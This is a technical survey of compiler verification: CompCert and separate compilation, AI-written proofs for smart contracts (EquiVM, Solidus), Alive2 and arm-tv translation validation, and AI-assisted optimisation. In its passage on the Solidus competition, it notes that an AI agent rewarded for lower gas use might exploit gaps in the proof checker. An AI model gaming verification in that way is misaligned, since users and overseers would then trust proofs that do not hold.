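By 2017 Vafeiadis and other researchers had designed a model that avoids these drawbacks for nearly all of C11's features. In it, a thread may promise to write a value later, and other threads may read that value at once. A thread may make a promise only if it could carry out the write by itself, without help from the promise. In Boehm's example neither thread could write 1 by itself, so neither can promise to, which prevents the circle. A thread that writes 1 regardless of what it reads can make the promise, so compilers and processors can still perform such a write early.

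## Verified compilers and the joining of separately compiled parts

Proofs about separate passes fit together only if they use the same definition of each language. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy began more than twenty years ago, meets this condition by giving every language it uses one exact definition, from C through the intermediate representations to assembly code. CompCert is verified, meaning that its developers proved once, for all programs it accepts, that compilation preserves behaviour. The proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, checks the proof.

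Suppose CompCert turns the C program s into the assembly program t, and s has no undefined behaviour. The theorem then gives

Beh(t) ⊆ Beh(s),

where Beh covers only what an outside observer could notice, such as calls to external functions. CompCert may also reject a program, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing.

### One pass at a time

To prove a pass correct, a developer defines a relation R between the states of the program before the pass and the states of the program after it. A state consists of the memory, the local variables and the current position in the code. The developer then proves that the two starting states are related, and that each step of the source program completes this diagram:

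```
source:   s  --- event --->  s′
          |                  |
          R                  R
          |                  |
target:   t  --- event --->  t′
```

If source state s is related to target state t and the source moves from s to s′, the target must be able to move from t to some t′ while producing the same visible events, and s′ and t′ must also be related. Repeating the argument for every step covers the whole run. Computer scientists call such a relation a simulation.

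Constant propagation, for example, replaces a variable with a number when an analysis shows that the variable always has that value. If x is always 0 at some point, the pass can turn the test `x > 0` into an unconditional jump. Its relation R holds only when the source and target are at the same place in the code with matching variables, and everything the analysis inferred is true of the source's current state. So when the source tests x, x is 0, and the source takes the branch that the target jumps to.

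The diagram shows that the target can do whatever the source does, which is the reverse of refinement. CompCert's developers work in this direction because one source instruction often becomes several target instructions, which makes the source easier to follow. At the end they reverse the result, which they can do because assembly code has only one possible next step once the replies from outside are fixed. If the target can reproduce a run of the source and has no other run, its only run is one the source allows.

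Each pass can have its own R. The proofs still chain together because refinement is transitive and every proof uses the same definition of each language. Two passes therefore cannot rely on opposite rules, as LLVM's passes did for branching on poison.

### What random testing found

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) gave independent evidence that this works. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that end by printing a checksum of their global variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's result differed from the majority, that compiler had probably miscompiled the program.

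A disagreement is evidence of a bug only if the program has a single correct answer. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and another 52 cases where a compiler may choose between several results. Csmith therefore analyses each program while generating it, discards unsafe fragments and wraps risky arithmetic in checks.

Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, with 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code for at least one valid program.

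CompCert's faults lay outside the proved passes. Six were in the front end, which reads the C text and which the proof did not yet fully cover. One of these made `-1 <= (1 && x)` false, although `1 && x` can only be 0 or 1. Two more faults came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the size limit on a 16-bit field, so CompCert generated instructions with numbers too large to fit. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected these instructions.

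Csmith found bugs in the middle passes of all the other compilers. Most optimisation happens in these passes, and none of those compilers had proofs for them. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no bugs in CompCert's middle passes, which are proved correct. Its test programs had no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamically allocated memory, so the result covers only part of C, but Csmith was designed to test the middle passes.

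### What remains to be trusted

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined everything that must be right for CompCert's proof to mean what it appears to mean. Coq has had about one critical bug a year. They think it highly unlikely that one of these bugs has let a faulty optimisation through, because a developer would have had to trigger it by accident without inspection or testing revealing it.

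CompCert's proof is about its Coq code, but the compiler that runs is in OCaml. A tool translates the Coq code into OCaml, which is then linked with handwritten OCaml code, such as the routine that assigns variables to processor registers. The proof does not assume that this routine's answers are right, but Coq's logic does assume that a function called twice with the same inputs gives the same answer. OCaml code that keeps internal state may not do so. Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that this ever causes a wrong result, but say it is not obvious that it can't.

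The definition of C matters more in practice. CompCert once reserved 3 bytes for an array where the standard requires 4, because it looked up the size of the wrong variable when two had the same name. A proof about CompCert's version of C cannot reveal such a difference from the standard. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, gave a similar reason for not using CompCert. The kernel's proofs use a different logic and might assume slightly different rules for C, so the two proofs might not fit together even if both were valid. He preferred to check the output of GCC.

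The list also includes the conventions that functions use to call each other. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) notes that CompCert's conventions must match those of the compiler that built the system's libraries. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a safety platform for nuclear plants whose engineers avoid every CompCert extension that lacks a proof, but still join the compiled files with an ordinary linker.

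### What the optimiser assumed about other files

Most C programs consist of many files, which programmers compile separately and then link. CompCert could always do this, but its original theorem covered only a complete program in a single file. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation*, extended the proof. If s₁ ∘ s₂ is the program made by linking two files, and CompCert turns s₁ into t₁ and s₂ into t₂, they wanted to show that

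Beh(t₁ ∘ t₂) ⊆ Beh(s₁ ∘ s₂).

For 13 of the 19 passes in CompCert 2.4 this was easy, because the pass T treats each file without regard to the others:

T(s₁) ∘ T(s₂) = T(s₁ ∘ s₂).

Compiling the files separately then gives the same result as compiling them together, and the old theorem already covers that.

The other six passes depend on the rest of the program. Most of the work was showing that the compiler's analyses only become more cautious when given less of the program. This was not true of one analysis, which caused a bug.

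In the researchers' example, the first file sets x to 1, writes 0 through a pointer called `xptr`, and prints x + x. It declares `xptr` as `extern` and `const`, meaning that another file may define it and that its value never changes. The second file defines `xptr` as the address of x. The write therefore sets x to 0, and the program should print 0, but CompCert 2.4 made it print 2.

CompCert found no value for `xptr` in the first file. Since a constant cannot receive a value later, the analysis concluded that `xptr` never had one and so could not point to x. It therefore treated x as still 1 after the write through `xptr`, and constant propagation replaced x + x with 2. The reasoning relied on an unstated assumption that no other file defines `xptr`, which holds if the first file is the whole program. The original theorem was still true because it never applied to linked files. CompCert's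 developers fixed the bug by ignoring `const` on variables that another file may define.

The second bug involved an axiom, a statement that the proof assumed. To convert some numbers to 64-bit integers, CompCert inserts calls to helper functions from its own library. The axiom stated that handwritten OCaml code had checked that the program did not define functions with the same names, but the code made no such check. When the researchers wrote a program that defined its own version of one helper, which always returned 3, converting 5.0 gave 3. The C standard reserves such names, so the program had undefined behaviour and CompCert was technically allowed to produce any result, but the axiom was still false. The developers replaced it with a check written and proved in Coq, and by 2022 Monniaux and Boulmé found no axioms left in CompCert about how external code behaves.

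The extension took less than two person-months and made the proof 2% longer, or 3% in a version that lets each file use different optimisation settings. CompCert adopted the approach in version 2.7, released in June 2016. The theorem covers compilation only as far as assembly code, so it does not cover the assembler or the linker.

### Calls to code from elsewhere

Kang and colleagues kept the proof short by requiring every file to pass through CompCert. But programs also call libraries built with other compilers, and some contain handwritten assembly. A theorem that covers these has to state what the caller may expect from unknown code.

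Suppose a function sets a local variable x to 0, stores 0 in a slot on the stack (the memory that holds a function's temporary data), and passes the slot's address to an outside function g. After the call, CompCert still treats x as 0, but it treats the slot's value as unknown, since g might have changed it. If the function had not shared the address, CompCert could have treated the slot's value as 0 too.

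This is correct only if g leaves alone any memory to which it has no pointer. CompCert's memory model guarantees this by giving pointers provenance. Each address consists of a block of memory and a position within it, and arithmetic can change only the position. Handwritten machine code, however, can calculate any address and write to it.

Several extensions of CompCert allow such mixed programs. *Compositional CompCert* covers compilation from Clight, a simplified form of C, to x86 assembly. CompCertX is meant for verifying operating-system kernels. Song, Cho and colleagues (2020) developed CompCertM to link C with handwritten assembly. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) consider CompCertO the most permissive of the extensions they survey in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*.

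| Extension | What the theorem demands of the other code |
|---|---|
| CompCert 2.7 | CompCert must have compiled it from C |
| Compositional CompCert | It must use CompCert's memory model and respect one relation between source and target memory, shared by all passes |
| CompCertX | Modules may not depend on each other in a circle, and functions may not change each other's stack data |
| CompCertM | It must behave equivalently in any two memories that a pass treats as equivalent |
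| CompCertO | It must follow CompCert's memory model and calling conventions |

The difference in effort can be large. *Compositional CompCert* took about ten person-months, more than doubled the size of each pass, and left out the front end and three optimisations: constant propagation, inlining and the removal of repeated calculations. Kang and colleagues give two likely reasons. Ordinary CompCert lets each pass choose its own relation R, but Compositional CompCert needs a common one that holds across calls in both directions. It also treats a call to another module as a call to unknown code, so the proof must show that functions compiled by CompCert satisfy everything it assumes about unknown functions. CompCertM lets passes keep different relations but requires the condition in the table.

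None of these theorems covers a C program that calls arbitrary machine code. Each moves some of the optimiser's assumptions into a contract, and somebody then has to show that the library or assembly routine meets it.

### When the boundary disappears

Inlining replaces a call with a copy of the function's body, which avoids the overhead of the call and lets the compiler optimise the copy for that caller. Kang and colleagues had little difficulty verifying inlining within one file. They had to show that the copied function is still the one the program uses after linking, and their linking rule ensures this by allowing only one definition of each function.

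Link-time optimisation extends inlining across files. The compiler stores each file in its intermediate representation and optimises the files together at link time. The theorems above relate each source module to its own compiled module and describe what happens at the calls between modules. After link-time optimisation, there may be no separate compiled modules, and inlining may have removed the calls.

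If the optimiser has the whole program, the older kind of theorem is enough, because the files are linked first and T(s₁ ∘ s₂) is an ordinary compilation of one complete program. The error with `xptr` would not occur, because the analysis would cover both files. But if even one library is already compiled, an optimiser that treats the remaining code as the whole program can make the same mistake.

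Replacing a module also becomes riskier. Suppose module B stores the number of free places in a car park, and its function `enter` subtracts one. Module A contains an inlined copy of `enter`. A new version of B stores the number of occupied places instead, so its `enter` adds one. Both versions of B satisfy the same contract, but A's copy still subtracts one from what is now the number of occupied places. Anyone who replaces B must therefore recompile A and redo any proof about A's compiled code, even though A's source has not changed.

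### One proof for each compiled program

A linking theorem for a whole compiler has to cover every program and all the code it might be linked with. Instead, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou use an AI agent to write a separate proof for each compiled program. Their system, EquiVM, works on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on the Ethereum blockchain. Smart contracts suit the method because they are small, at most 24 KB once compiled, and nobody can change their code after deployment.

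The agent first writes a specification of the contract in a language called Stele and runs random tests to compare the specification with the compiled code. It then writes a proof in Lean, another proof assistant, that every run of the compiled code either matches a run of the specification or runs out of gas, the fee that Ethereum charges for computation. Lean checks the proof, so neither the agent nor the compiler has to be trusted.

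With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the system proved 35 contracts, including core parts of the Uniswap and Compound financial services. The researchers measured nine of the proofs in detail. Each took 6 to 35 hours. Four needed no human input after the first prompt, and the others needed one to five more prompts. The largest used about 20 million tokens of new input, 699 million of cached input and 4 million of output. The agent ran on two subscriptions at $200 a month each, and the evaluation took less than a month. That comes to under $45 for each of the nine proofs, including the specifications and later repairs, but flat subscription prices are a poor guide to the cost at metered rates.

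Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou need no assumptions about the code that a contract calls. When the specification makes an outside call, it runs whatever code is stored at that address, using the same formal model of the Ethereum machine as the compiled contract. This is practical because the machine allows only a contract's own code to write to its permanent storage. CompCert's theorem has to assume a comparable guarantee because an ordinary processor does not provide one between functions of the same program.

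The proofs also exposed compiler assumptions. A contract written in the language Vyper stores five 160-bit addresses in 256-bit words, and the compiled code does not clear the unused bits when it reads them. The theorem therefore assumes that all five stored values are below 2¹⁶⁰. In two other contracts, the agent encountered a known bug in the compiler for Solidity, Ethereum's main language. The bug could leave old data in place when a contract replaced a stored array, and random tests had not caught it. The researchers switched to fixed compiler versions and verified the new code, not the code already deployed.

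Inlining can make a proof much harder to repair. The original proof for Safe, a widely used wallet contract, took 18 hours. After changes to the source code, the agent repaired it in 39 minutes to 1 hour 41 minutes. Repairing it for a stronger setting on the same optimiser took 28 minutes, because most of the reasoning stayed the same and only its position in the code moved. Repairing it for a compilation method that inlined and specialised shared functions took 11 hours and 14 prompts, and the researchers describe the result as largely a new proof.

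### Letting AI build the compiler

A verified compiler spreads its cost over every program it compiles. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes Solidus, which translates Yul, the intermediate language of the Solidity compiler, into Ethereum machine code. AI agents built Solidus in 2026 for Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, and no human wrote or read any of the code. The agents worked for more than 1,700 hours and cost about $150,000 at standard rates.

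People still made some of the important decisions. The agents spent days trying to prove that the source and compiled programs agreed in every state that a particular outside world could be in. The humans suggested proving the stronger claim that the programs agree whatever the outside world does, provided that the same call always gets the same reply. This was easier because if both programs make the same call and receive the same reply, they continue to agree, and the proof needs no details about the code that replied. People also had to judge which changes to the specification were acceptable, because the exact theorem became clear only as the work progressed.

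The finished part of Solidus does not yet cover Solidity itself, which has no official formal definition. It also produced almost three times as much code as the ordinary compiler. Paradigm therefore opened a competition to reduce the gas used by a private set of test contracts. Paradigm's *How it works* allows entrants to rewrite any pass, intermediate language or internal proof, but not the main theorem or the definitions it depends on. Paradigm's *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler* (2026) records a 33% fall in gas use between 22 and 30 July, from 90.7 million to 60.8 million units, with the theorem still proved.

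Only the compiler's outer boundary is fixed, so its passes may exploit any fact about one another as long as the entrant can prove the final theorem. This suits an aggressive optimiser, but the outer contract has to include everything users care about. The theorem covers only programs that Solidus accepts, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Paradigm uses tests to check that useful programs still compile.

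Monniaux and Boulmé could assume that CompCert's developers would not look for bugs in the proof checker. Competition also weakens that reassurance, because a contestant, or an AI agent rewarded for a lower score, might look for them. Paradigm permits only three standard axioms. This rules out a shortcut in Lean that adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, and that EquiVM uses for large calculations. Even so, Paradigm expects that some entries could exploit gaps in the verification, and it describes Solidus as not ready for production.

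Such proofs can also be automated without AI. *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs* (Chlipala, 2026) describes a tool that takes the definition of a compiler for a language new to it and proves the compiler correct without human hints. Dustin Jamner is the first author of the underlying paper, which will appear at the programming-languages conference POPL in January 2027. An e-graph is a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. Each rewrite rule can merge groups, so the tool can explore a very large number of ways to write an expression without listing each one.

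The method applies to a particular family of compilers for functional languages, in which programs can pass functions as ordinary values. A typical pass removes the need for a function to return. It changes `square(x)`, which returns x × x, into `square(x, k)`, which passes x × x to another function k that carries out the rest of the program. A later pass bundles any outside variables that a function uses and passes them explicitly. After each pass, a type system can check that the program will not crash. Chlipala points out that these compilers are not much like GCC or Clang (the C compiler built on LLVM), both of which soon move to intermediate languages without such guarantees.

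## Translation validation: checking each result instead of the optimiser

Production compilers are harder to prove correct than CompCert or Solidus. In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) judged a full proof of LLVM, which then had about 2.6 million lines of C++, impractical. They used a less demanding method called translation validation, which compares the program before and after an optimisation and tries to prove that the new version refines the old one. Each proof covers only that pair of programs, so the check has to run again after every optimisation. But nobody has to understand or trust the optimiser, whether it is a compiler pass, a random search or an AI system, because the validator needs only the code before and after the change.

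Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced the method in 1998, for programs translated into C from Signal, a language for systems that react continuously to their inputs. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, who review this history, point out that the validator was tailored to the code one particular translator produced. In 2000 George Necula applied the method to GCC's optimisation passes without any help from the compiler. His validator still required every branch in the optimised program to correspond to a branch in the original, and at matching points it could relate the two programs' variables only by equality.

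The method can also check the last step, compilation, for a program that is already verified. In 2013 Thomas Sewell and others did this for seL4, comparing the kernel's 9,500 lines of C with the ARM machine code that GCC produced from them. At the modest optimisation setting -O1, every function passed except three with nested loops. At the higher setting -O2, 145 of 225 passed. The rest may still be correct, since a validator can reject a correct translation when it cannot find a proof.

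Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Xavier Leroy combined the two approaches. They proved that validators for two of CompCert's optimisations were correct, and built those validators into the compiler. The optimisations themselves have not been proved correct, but CompCert keeps its guarantee as long as it uses only the results that the validators accept.

### How Alive2 compares two functions

Alive2 translates each of two versions of a function in LLVM's IR into a logical formula that describes what the function does on every possible input. Each variable becomes a value paired with a flag that records whether the variable is poison. An undef value becomes a new unknown every time the function uses it. Branches become if-then-else expressions. The formula gives the function's final state, which consists of its return value, the contents of memory, and whether it has done anything undefined.

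Alive2 passes both formulas to Z3, an SMT solver. Such a solver either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. If neither function makes arbitrary choices, the new version is correct when

for every valid input I, old(I) ⊒ new(I),

where ⊒ means that the new final state is either the same as the old one or more precisely defined. Alive2 asks the solver for an exception, that is, a valid input for which this relation fails. If the solver finds one, Alive2 prints it as a counterexample. If the solver proves that there is none, the change is correct. A function that contains undef or freeze can have several results for one input, so in that case Alive2 asks for an input together with a result that the new version can produce and the old one does not allow.

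In practice Alive2 splits this check into smaller ones, which are easier for the solver and give clearer error messages. It checks, in order, whether the new version does something undefined where the old one did not, whether it returns poison or undef where the old one returned something better defined, whether ordinary return values differ, and whether memory differs. It doesn't use the simpler test of plain equality because, as Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1*, compilers often change what code means in ways the language allows.

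### Two divisions by 8192

Briles and Regehr, in *Translation validation for LLVM’s RISC-V Backend*, show Alive2 accepting a common optimisation. The old function divides an unsigned 32-bit number x by 8192, and the new one shifts x right by 13 places. Since 8192 is 2¹³, dropping the lowest 13 bits is the same as dividing and discarding the remainder. The solver looks for an x with

x / 8192 ≠ x >> 13

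and proves that none of the 2³² possible values will do. If x is poison, both results are poison, which is also acceptable.

The same change is wrong for signed numbers. Signed division rounds towards zero, so −1 / 8192 is 0. But a computer stores −1 as 32 ones, and a signed right shift fills the empty places on the left with copies of the leftmost bit, so the result is still −1. The solver can therefore return −1, or any other negative number that is not a multiple of 8192, as a counterexample. A correct fast version adds 8191 to negative numbers before shifting, which turns −1 into 8190 and gives 0.

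The plain shift is also correct if x is never negative. LLVM's IR has an instruction, `llvm.assume`, for stating this inside the function, and Alive2 then checks only the inputs that satisfy it. But if x is never negative only because no caller passes a negative value, and nobody has stated this in the function, Alive2 rejects the change.

### What Alive2 found in LLVM

Lopes and colleagues first ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite, in which about 36,000 functions test changes to the IR. These tests normally compare the optimised code with a stored text, so they pass even if the developer stored a wrong answer. Alive2 reported 121 violations of refinement, of which 15 came from faults in Alive2 or from tests that are supposed to fail. Lopes and colleagues traced the causes, left out known problems and reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed by publication. Lee, Kim and colleagues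 describe a more precise treatment of memory in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation*, and used it to find 21 new bugs in optimisations that affect memory.

One of the 47 involved adding four 8-bit numbers, a + b + c + d. To use fewer instructions, LLVM computed a + c and b + d side by side and then added the two results. The additions carried a flag that makes the result poison if it overflows. With the values 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original order gives 0, 100 and 0, which all fit in 8 bits. In the new order, a + c is 200, above the maximum of 127, so the result is poison. A processor would probably still get 0, because the overflows cancel out, so running the program in a test might not reveal the mistake. But a later pass could exploit the poison. The fix removed the flag from the new additions.

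Other violations showed that LLVM's developers disagreed about the language. The manual was vague about how the instruction `select`, which chooses between two values, should treat poison. At least five rules were possible, and different parts of LLVM followed different ones, which caused miscompilations in real programs. The researchers had to get the developers to agree on a rule before anyone could say which passes were wrong. Their work led to eight corrections to the manual. They ask only that LLVM follow a single definition, even if it isn't theirs.

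### Checking machine code

Alive2 was designed for the middle of the compiler, where both programs are in LLVM's IR. The backend, which turns the IR into machine instructions, performs many optimisations of its own. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) describes arm-tv, a tool that checks LLVM's 64-bit ARM backend, which produces code for billions of phones. After LLVM compiles a function to ARM assembly, arm-tv translates the assembly back into IR, simplifies the result with LLVM's ordinary optimiser, and uses Alive2 to check whether it refines the original function.

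A function in the IR simply has arguments and a return value. In machine code, these are in particular registers or on the stack, and separately compiled functions work together only if they follow the same calling convention. The convention is a contract, so arm-tv has to check that each function meets its obligations and must not let a function rely on anything else. Its rules include the following:

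- When a function starts, every register that the convention leaves unspecified may hold any value. The solver can choose whichever value would make the function fail.
- The stack pointer must always be a multiple of 16.
- Before it returns, a function must restore the registers that the convention reserves for its caller.
- After calling another function, it may not rely on the remaining registers, because the other function may have overwritten them.
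- If the IR marks a small argument for extension to a full register, the caller must fill the extra bits correctly, and the function may rely on this. For a marked return value, the obligation falls on the function.

LLVM relied on some undocumented rules. When a program stores a 5-bit number in an 8-bit byte, either the code that writes it must set the three spare bits to zero or the code that reads it must ignore them. LLVM's reading code relied on them being zero. The researchers turned this assumption into a contract by making Alive2 check it for every write and assume it for every read. They could find no stable rule for some unusual vectors, so arm-tv does not check functions that take these vectors as arguments.

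LLVM also has two instruction selectors for 64-bit ARM (the components that choose machine instructions), and they implemented the rules for a Boolean argument differently. If LLVM marks an argument for sign extension, the caller must copy the argument's top bit into the rest of the register. "True" is a single 1, so it becomes 32 ones, or −1. But under ARM's convention, a Boolean is first padded with zeros to eight bits, and extending that gives 1. One selector used −1 and the other used 1. Suppose a function should return n minus the Boolean. Code written for −1 can add the register to n, but if the caller passes 1, the function returns n + 1 instead of n − 1. arm-tv reported this as an error because its developers had chosen the reading that gives 1. LLVM's developers settled on −1, so the other selector and arm-tv had to change.

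In another case, a function replaced one byte in a 16-byte vector. If the position was above 15, LLVM's IR made the new vector poison, but the machine code wrote the byte to memory outside the vector. An attacker who controlled the position might have been able to exploit this. The corrected code keeps only the lowest four bits of the position, so the write stays inside the vector.

Between April 2022 and July 2025, Berger and colleagues found 45 previously unknown miscompilations, 39 of which have been fixed. Most came from randomly generated or altered functions and none from the SPEC CPU 2017 benchmark programs, so the total doesn't measure how often ordinary software is miscompiled.

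Briles and Regehr later extended the tool to RISC-V processors and found only one miscompilation specific to them, probably because arm-tv had already exposed many of the easier bugs in shared code. The miscompiled function counts the zeros at the right-hand end of a binary number and returns 0 if the whole number is 0. For 8-bit numbers, LLVM first sets an extra bit just beyond the number, so that the count for 0 is 8. It then keeps only the last three bits of the count using a bitwise AND with 7 (binary 111), which turns 8 into 0 and leaves smaller counts unchanged. This method works only if the width is a power of two, but LLVM also applied it to 7-bit numbers, using 6 (binary 110). That turns a count of 1 into 0, so the function gives the wrong answer for the input 2.

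### Changes that cross a function boundary

Alive2 checks one function at a time and assumes that a call to an unknown function may return any value and change memory in any way. This makes the results easy to combine, because if every new function refines its old version no matter what the other functions do, the new program refines the old one.

It also means that Alive2 rejects a change that is correct only because of how a neighbouring function is implemented. If the caller in the sorting example drops its lookup, the solver can choose a result that orders the ties differently and report it as a counterexample.

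An optimiser can avoid the rejection by inlining the sort into its caller. Alive2 doesn't check the inlining, because it skips steps that involve several functions, but it can check later changes to the merged function. It may then accept the missing lookup, because the merged function contains the code that keeps ties in order, but the proof is valid only for that merged code.

The validator can make its own unstated assumptions about other functions. Lopes and colleagues tested Alive2 on 36 known LLVM bugs chosen at random, and it found 29. It missed five of the other seven because, to keep its formulas manageable, it assumed that a called function never changes the caller's local variables, even if the caller has passed it their addresses.

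### Loops, time limits and threads

The other two misses involved loops. One was an infinite loop, which Alive2 doesn't support, and the other had to repeat about 65,000 times before the error appeared. Alive2 replaces a loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and ignores any run that needs more. If the solver finishes, Alive2 finds every error within that limit but none beyond it. Some optimisations require a high limit. If LLVM combines 32 repetitions into a single vector operation, Alive2 needs at least 64 copies of the original body to cover two rounds of the new loop. In experiments on LLVM's tests, raising the limit reduced the number of functions that Alive2 could prove correct, because it ran out of time or memory on more of them.

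Lopes and colleagues also ran Alive2 on five complete applications, with a limit of one minute per solver call. The table counts only the pairs in which a function's versions before and after optimisation differed.

| Program | Proved correct | Violations | Out of time or memory | Unsupported features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bzip2 | 333 | 10 | 735 | 1,125 |
| gzip | 884 | 4 | 965 | 754 |
| oggenc | 440 | 4 | 660 | 663 |
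| ph7 | 1,393 | 28 | 1,372 | 2,755 |
| SQLite | 2,314 | 38 | 2,202 | 7,543 |

Alive2 proved only about a fifth of the changes in SQLite. Developers can reduce the numbers in the last column by adding features, but allowing more time does little to reduce those in the column before it. Raising the limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%.

arm-tv, with ten minutes per function, ran out of time on 3.1% of the functions in LLVM's tests but on 40% of those from SPEC. The SPEC functions are larger and use more pointers. Berger and colleagues name large functions created by heavy inlining as a remaining obstacle, so removing a boundary between functions can also make the result too big to check. The user then has to discard the optimisation or accept it without a proof.

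Neither tool covers programs whose threads interact. Alive2 compares memory only when a function returns, so its definition of refinement allows a compiler to add a write and undo it before then, as in one of Boehm's examples, even though another thread could see the temporary value. Berger and colleagues do not plan to make arm-tv reason about several threads at once, though they think it could check simpler rules, such as whether the backend has illegally moved a memory access past a synchronisation instruction. Alive2 also does not compare running time, so it accepts a change that makes a function slower or makes its speed depend on secret data.

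### Errors that the validator misses

Even when Alive2 reports a proof, trusting it means trusting Z3, Alive2's 23,000 lines of C++ and its definition of LLVM's IR. While developing Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that could make Z3 give a wrong answer. arm-tv also depends on LLVM's own optimiser to simplify the code before the final check.

False alarms are fairly easy to find because someone can examine each error that Alive2 reports, but a missed error produces no report. To test for missed errors, a developer needs pairs of functions that definitely behave differently, and LLVM miscompiles code too rarely to supply many. In 2024, Regehr and Livinskii tried two ways of getting such pairs in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*.

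They modified YARPGen, a generator of random C and C++ programs, to produce a function and a slightly altered copy, both without undefined behaviour. They ran both and kept the pair only if the results differed for some input. Alive2 should reject every such pair, so any pair it proved correct would reveal a bug.

The other source was Minotaur, a superoptimiser that tries a huge number of replacements for pieces of code and uses Alive2 to reject the wrong ones. If Alive2 accepted a wrong replacement, Minotaur could put it into the compiled program. The researchers routinely compile large open-source programs with Minotaur and run the programs' tests, so they have a reasonable chance of noticing such an error.

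They summarised their findings as "Not much!" This is good evidence for ordinary calculations, but both methods have gaps. The YARPGen pairs have no undefined behaviour, so they cannot reveal errors in how Alive2 handles it, and Minotaur's mistakes show up only if a program's tests trigger them. Regehr and Livinskii suspect that any remaining bugs are in features that neither tool exercises much, such as function attributes, which state facts about a function or its arguments. Berger and colleagues have a similar worry about arm-tv, because they have no list of calling-convention rules that they know to be complete.

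### Help from the compiler's records

A validator given only the two programs has to work out which parts correspond. The compiler had this information when it made the change, and Mikek (2025), in *Towards Compiler-Guided Static Analysis*, proposes keeping it by recording how LLVM turns an ordinary loop into a vector loop. If each round of the vector loop does the work of k ordinary repetitions, then p repetitions of the original should match p/k vector rounds, rounded down, followed by the remaining p mod k repetitions in a "clean-up" loop. With p = 10 and k = 4, that is two vector rounds and two clean-up repetitions. Given this match, a validator could compare the loops piece by piece for any p, instead of copying their bodies up to a limit.

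In 2026 Mikek, Chathur Bommineni, Qirun Zhang and Thomas Reps published DESTIVA, a tool that makes Alive2 faster. LLVM tags the instructions that each pass changes, and Alive2 checks only the tagged part of the function. According to Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, DESTIVA works only on functions without loops, and its answers are reliable only if the tags are correct. In *Compiler-assisted Translation Validation*, Zhang (2026) presented using such records for several LLVM passes as a way to make validation faster and more widely applicable.

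Errors in the two kinds of record have different consequences. If LLVM suggests a wrong match between two loops, the validator merely fails to prove that the matched parts agree. But if LLVM changes an instruction without tagging it, the validator never checks that instruction, so the optimiser becomes part of the trusted base, which translation validation was meant to avoid. An AI system that rewrites a whole function may have no reliable record of its steps, but it could still suggest a match for the validator to check.

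### Proofs written by a language model

Wang and Xie (2024), in *Enhancing Translation Validation of Compiler Transformations with Large Language Models*, trained language models to predict whether a change was correct when Alive2's solver could not decide. These predictions may help a developer choose which changes to examine, but they do not prove a change correct or incorrect.

In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead have the model write a proof for Lean to check. Their tool, Trivet, first splits the problem into cases according to what could be undefined or poison. It handles undefined behaviour in the old function automatically, so the model has to prove only that the ordinary results agree and that the new function introduces nothing undefined. At the same time, the model looks for a counterexample, which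 Lean also checks.

Trivet settled 147 of 148 cases, proving all 74 correct changes and refuting 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. Of 30 correct changes with fixed-width numbers and no loops, Alive2 proved 20 and ran out of time on 10. Trivet can also prove a change for numbers of every width at once, whereas Alive2 has to check each width separately. Trivet's proofs about loops hold for any number of repetitions. However, it handles only a restricted class of loops, and its loop-free cases are single blocks of code without branches, which are much simpler than the large, pointer-heavy functions on which arm-tv ran out of time.

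## Superoptimisers and language models that rewrite code

When an AI system helps optimise code, something else has to establish that the result is correct. The source of that assurance depends on how much of the rewriting the AI does.

The most cautious designs let the AI choose only among transformations that the compiler already contains. Google's MLGO, for example, uses a trained model inside LLVM to decide which function calls to inline. *AutoPass* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to tune a compiler's optimisation decisions, and in *REASONING COMPILER* a language model suggests transformations to a tree search. If the AI chooses badly, the program runs slowly, but it stays correct as long as the compiler's passes are correct in every combination the AI might choose. LLVM's loop unswitching and value numbering did not meet this condition, and an AI system that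 tries unusual combinations may find conflicts that ordinary settings rarely trigger.

*HintPilot* (Jiang, Yao and colleagues) uses a language model to write compiler hints instead of new code. The risk depends on the hint. A request to unroll a loop four times is advice that a correct compiler can follow safely. But adding C's `restrict` keyword to a pointer is a promise that the program won't change the same memory through another pointer, and if the promise is false, the program has undefined behaviour. If an AI system adds `restrict` because the program then runs faster, it introduces an assumption that nobody has checked.

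Other systems let the AI write new code, use a prover to compare it with the old, and discard any rewrite that the prover cannot confirm. The guarantee depends on the prover and its definition of the programming language. Where no prover can handle the code, developers often accept any rewrite that passes their tests, and the guarantee covers only the inputs they tried.

### Searching for faster code

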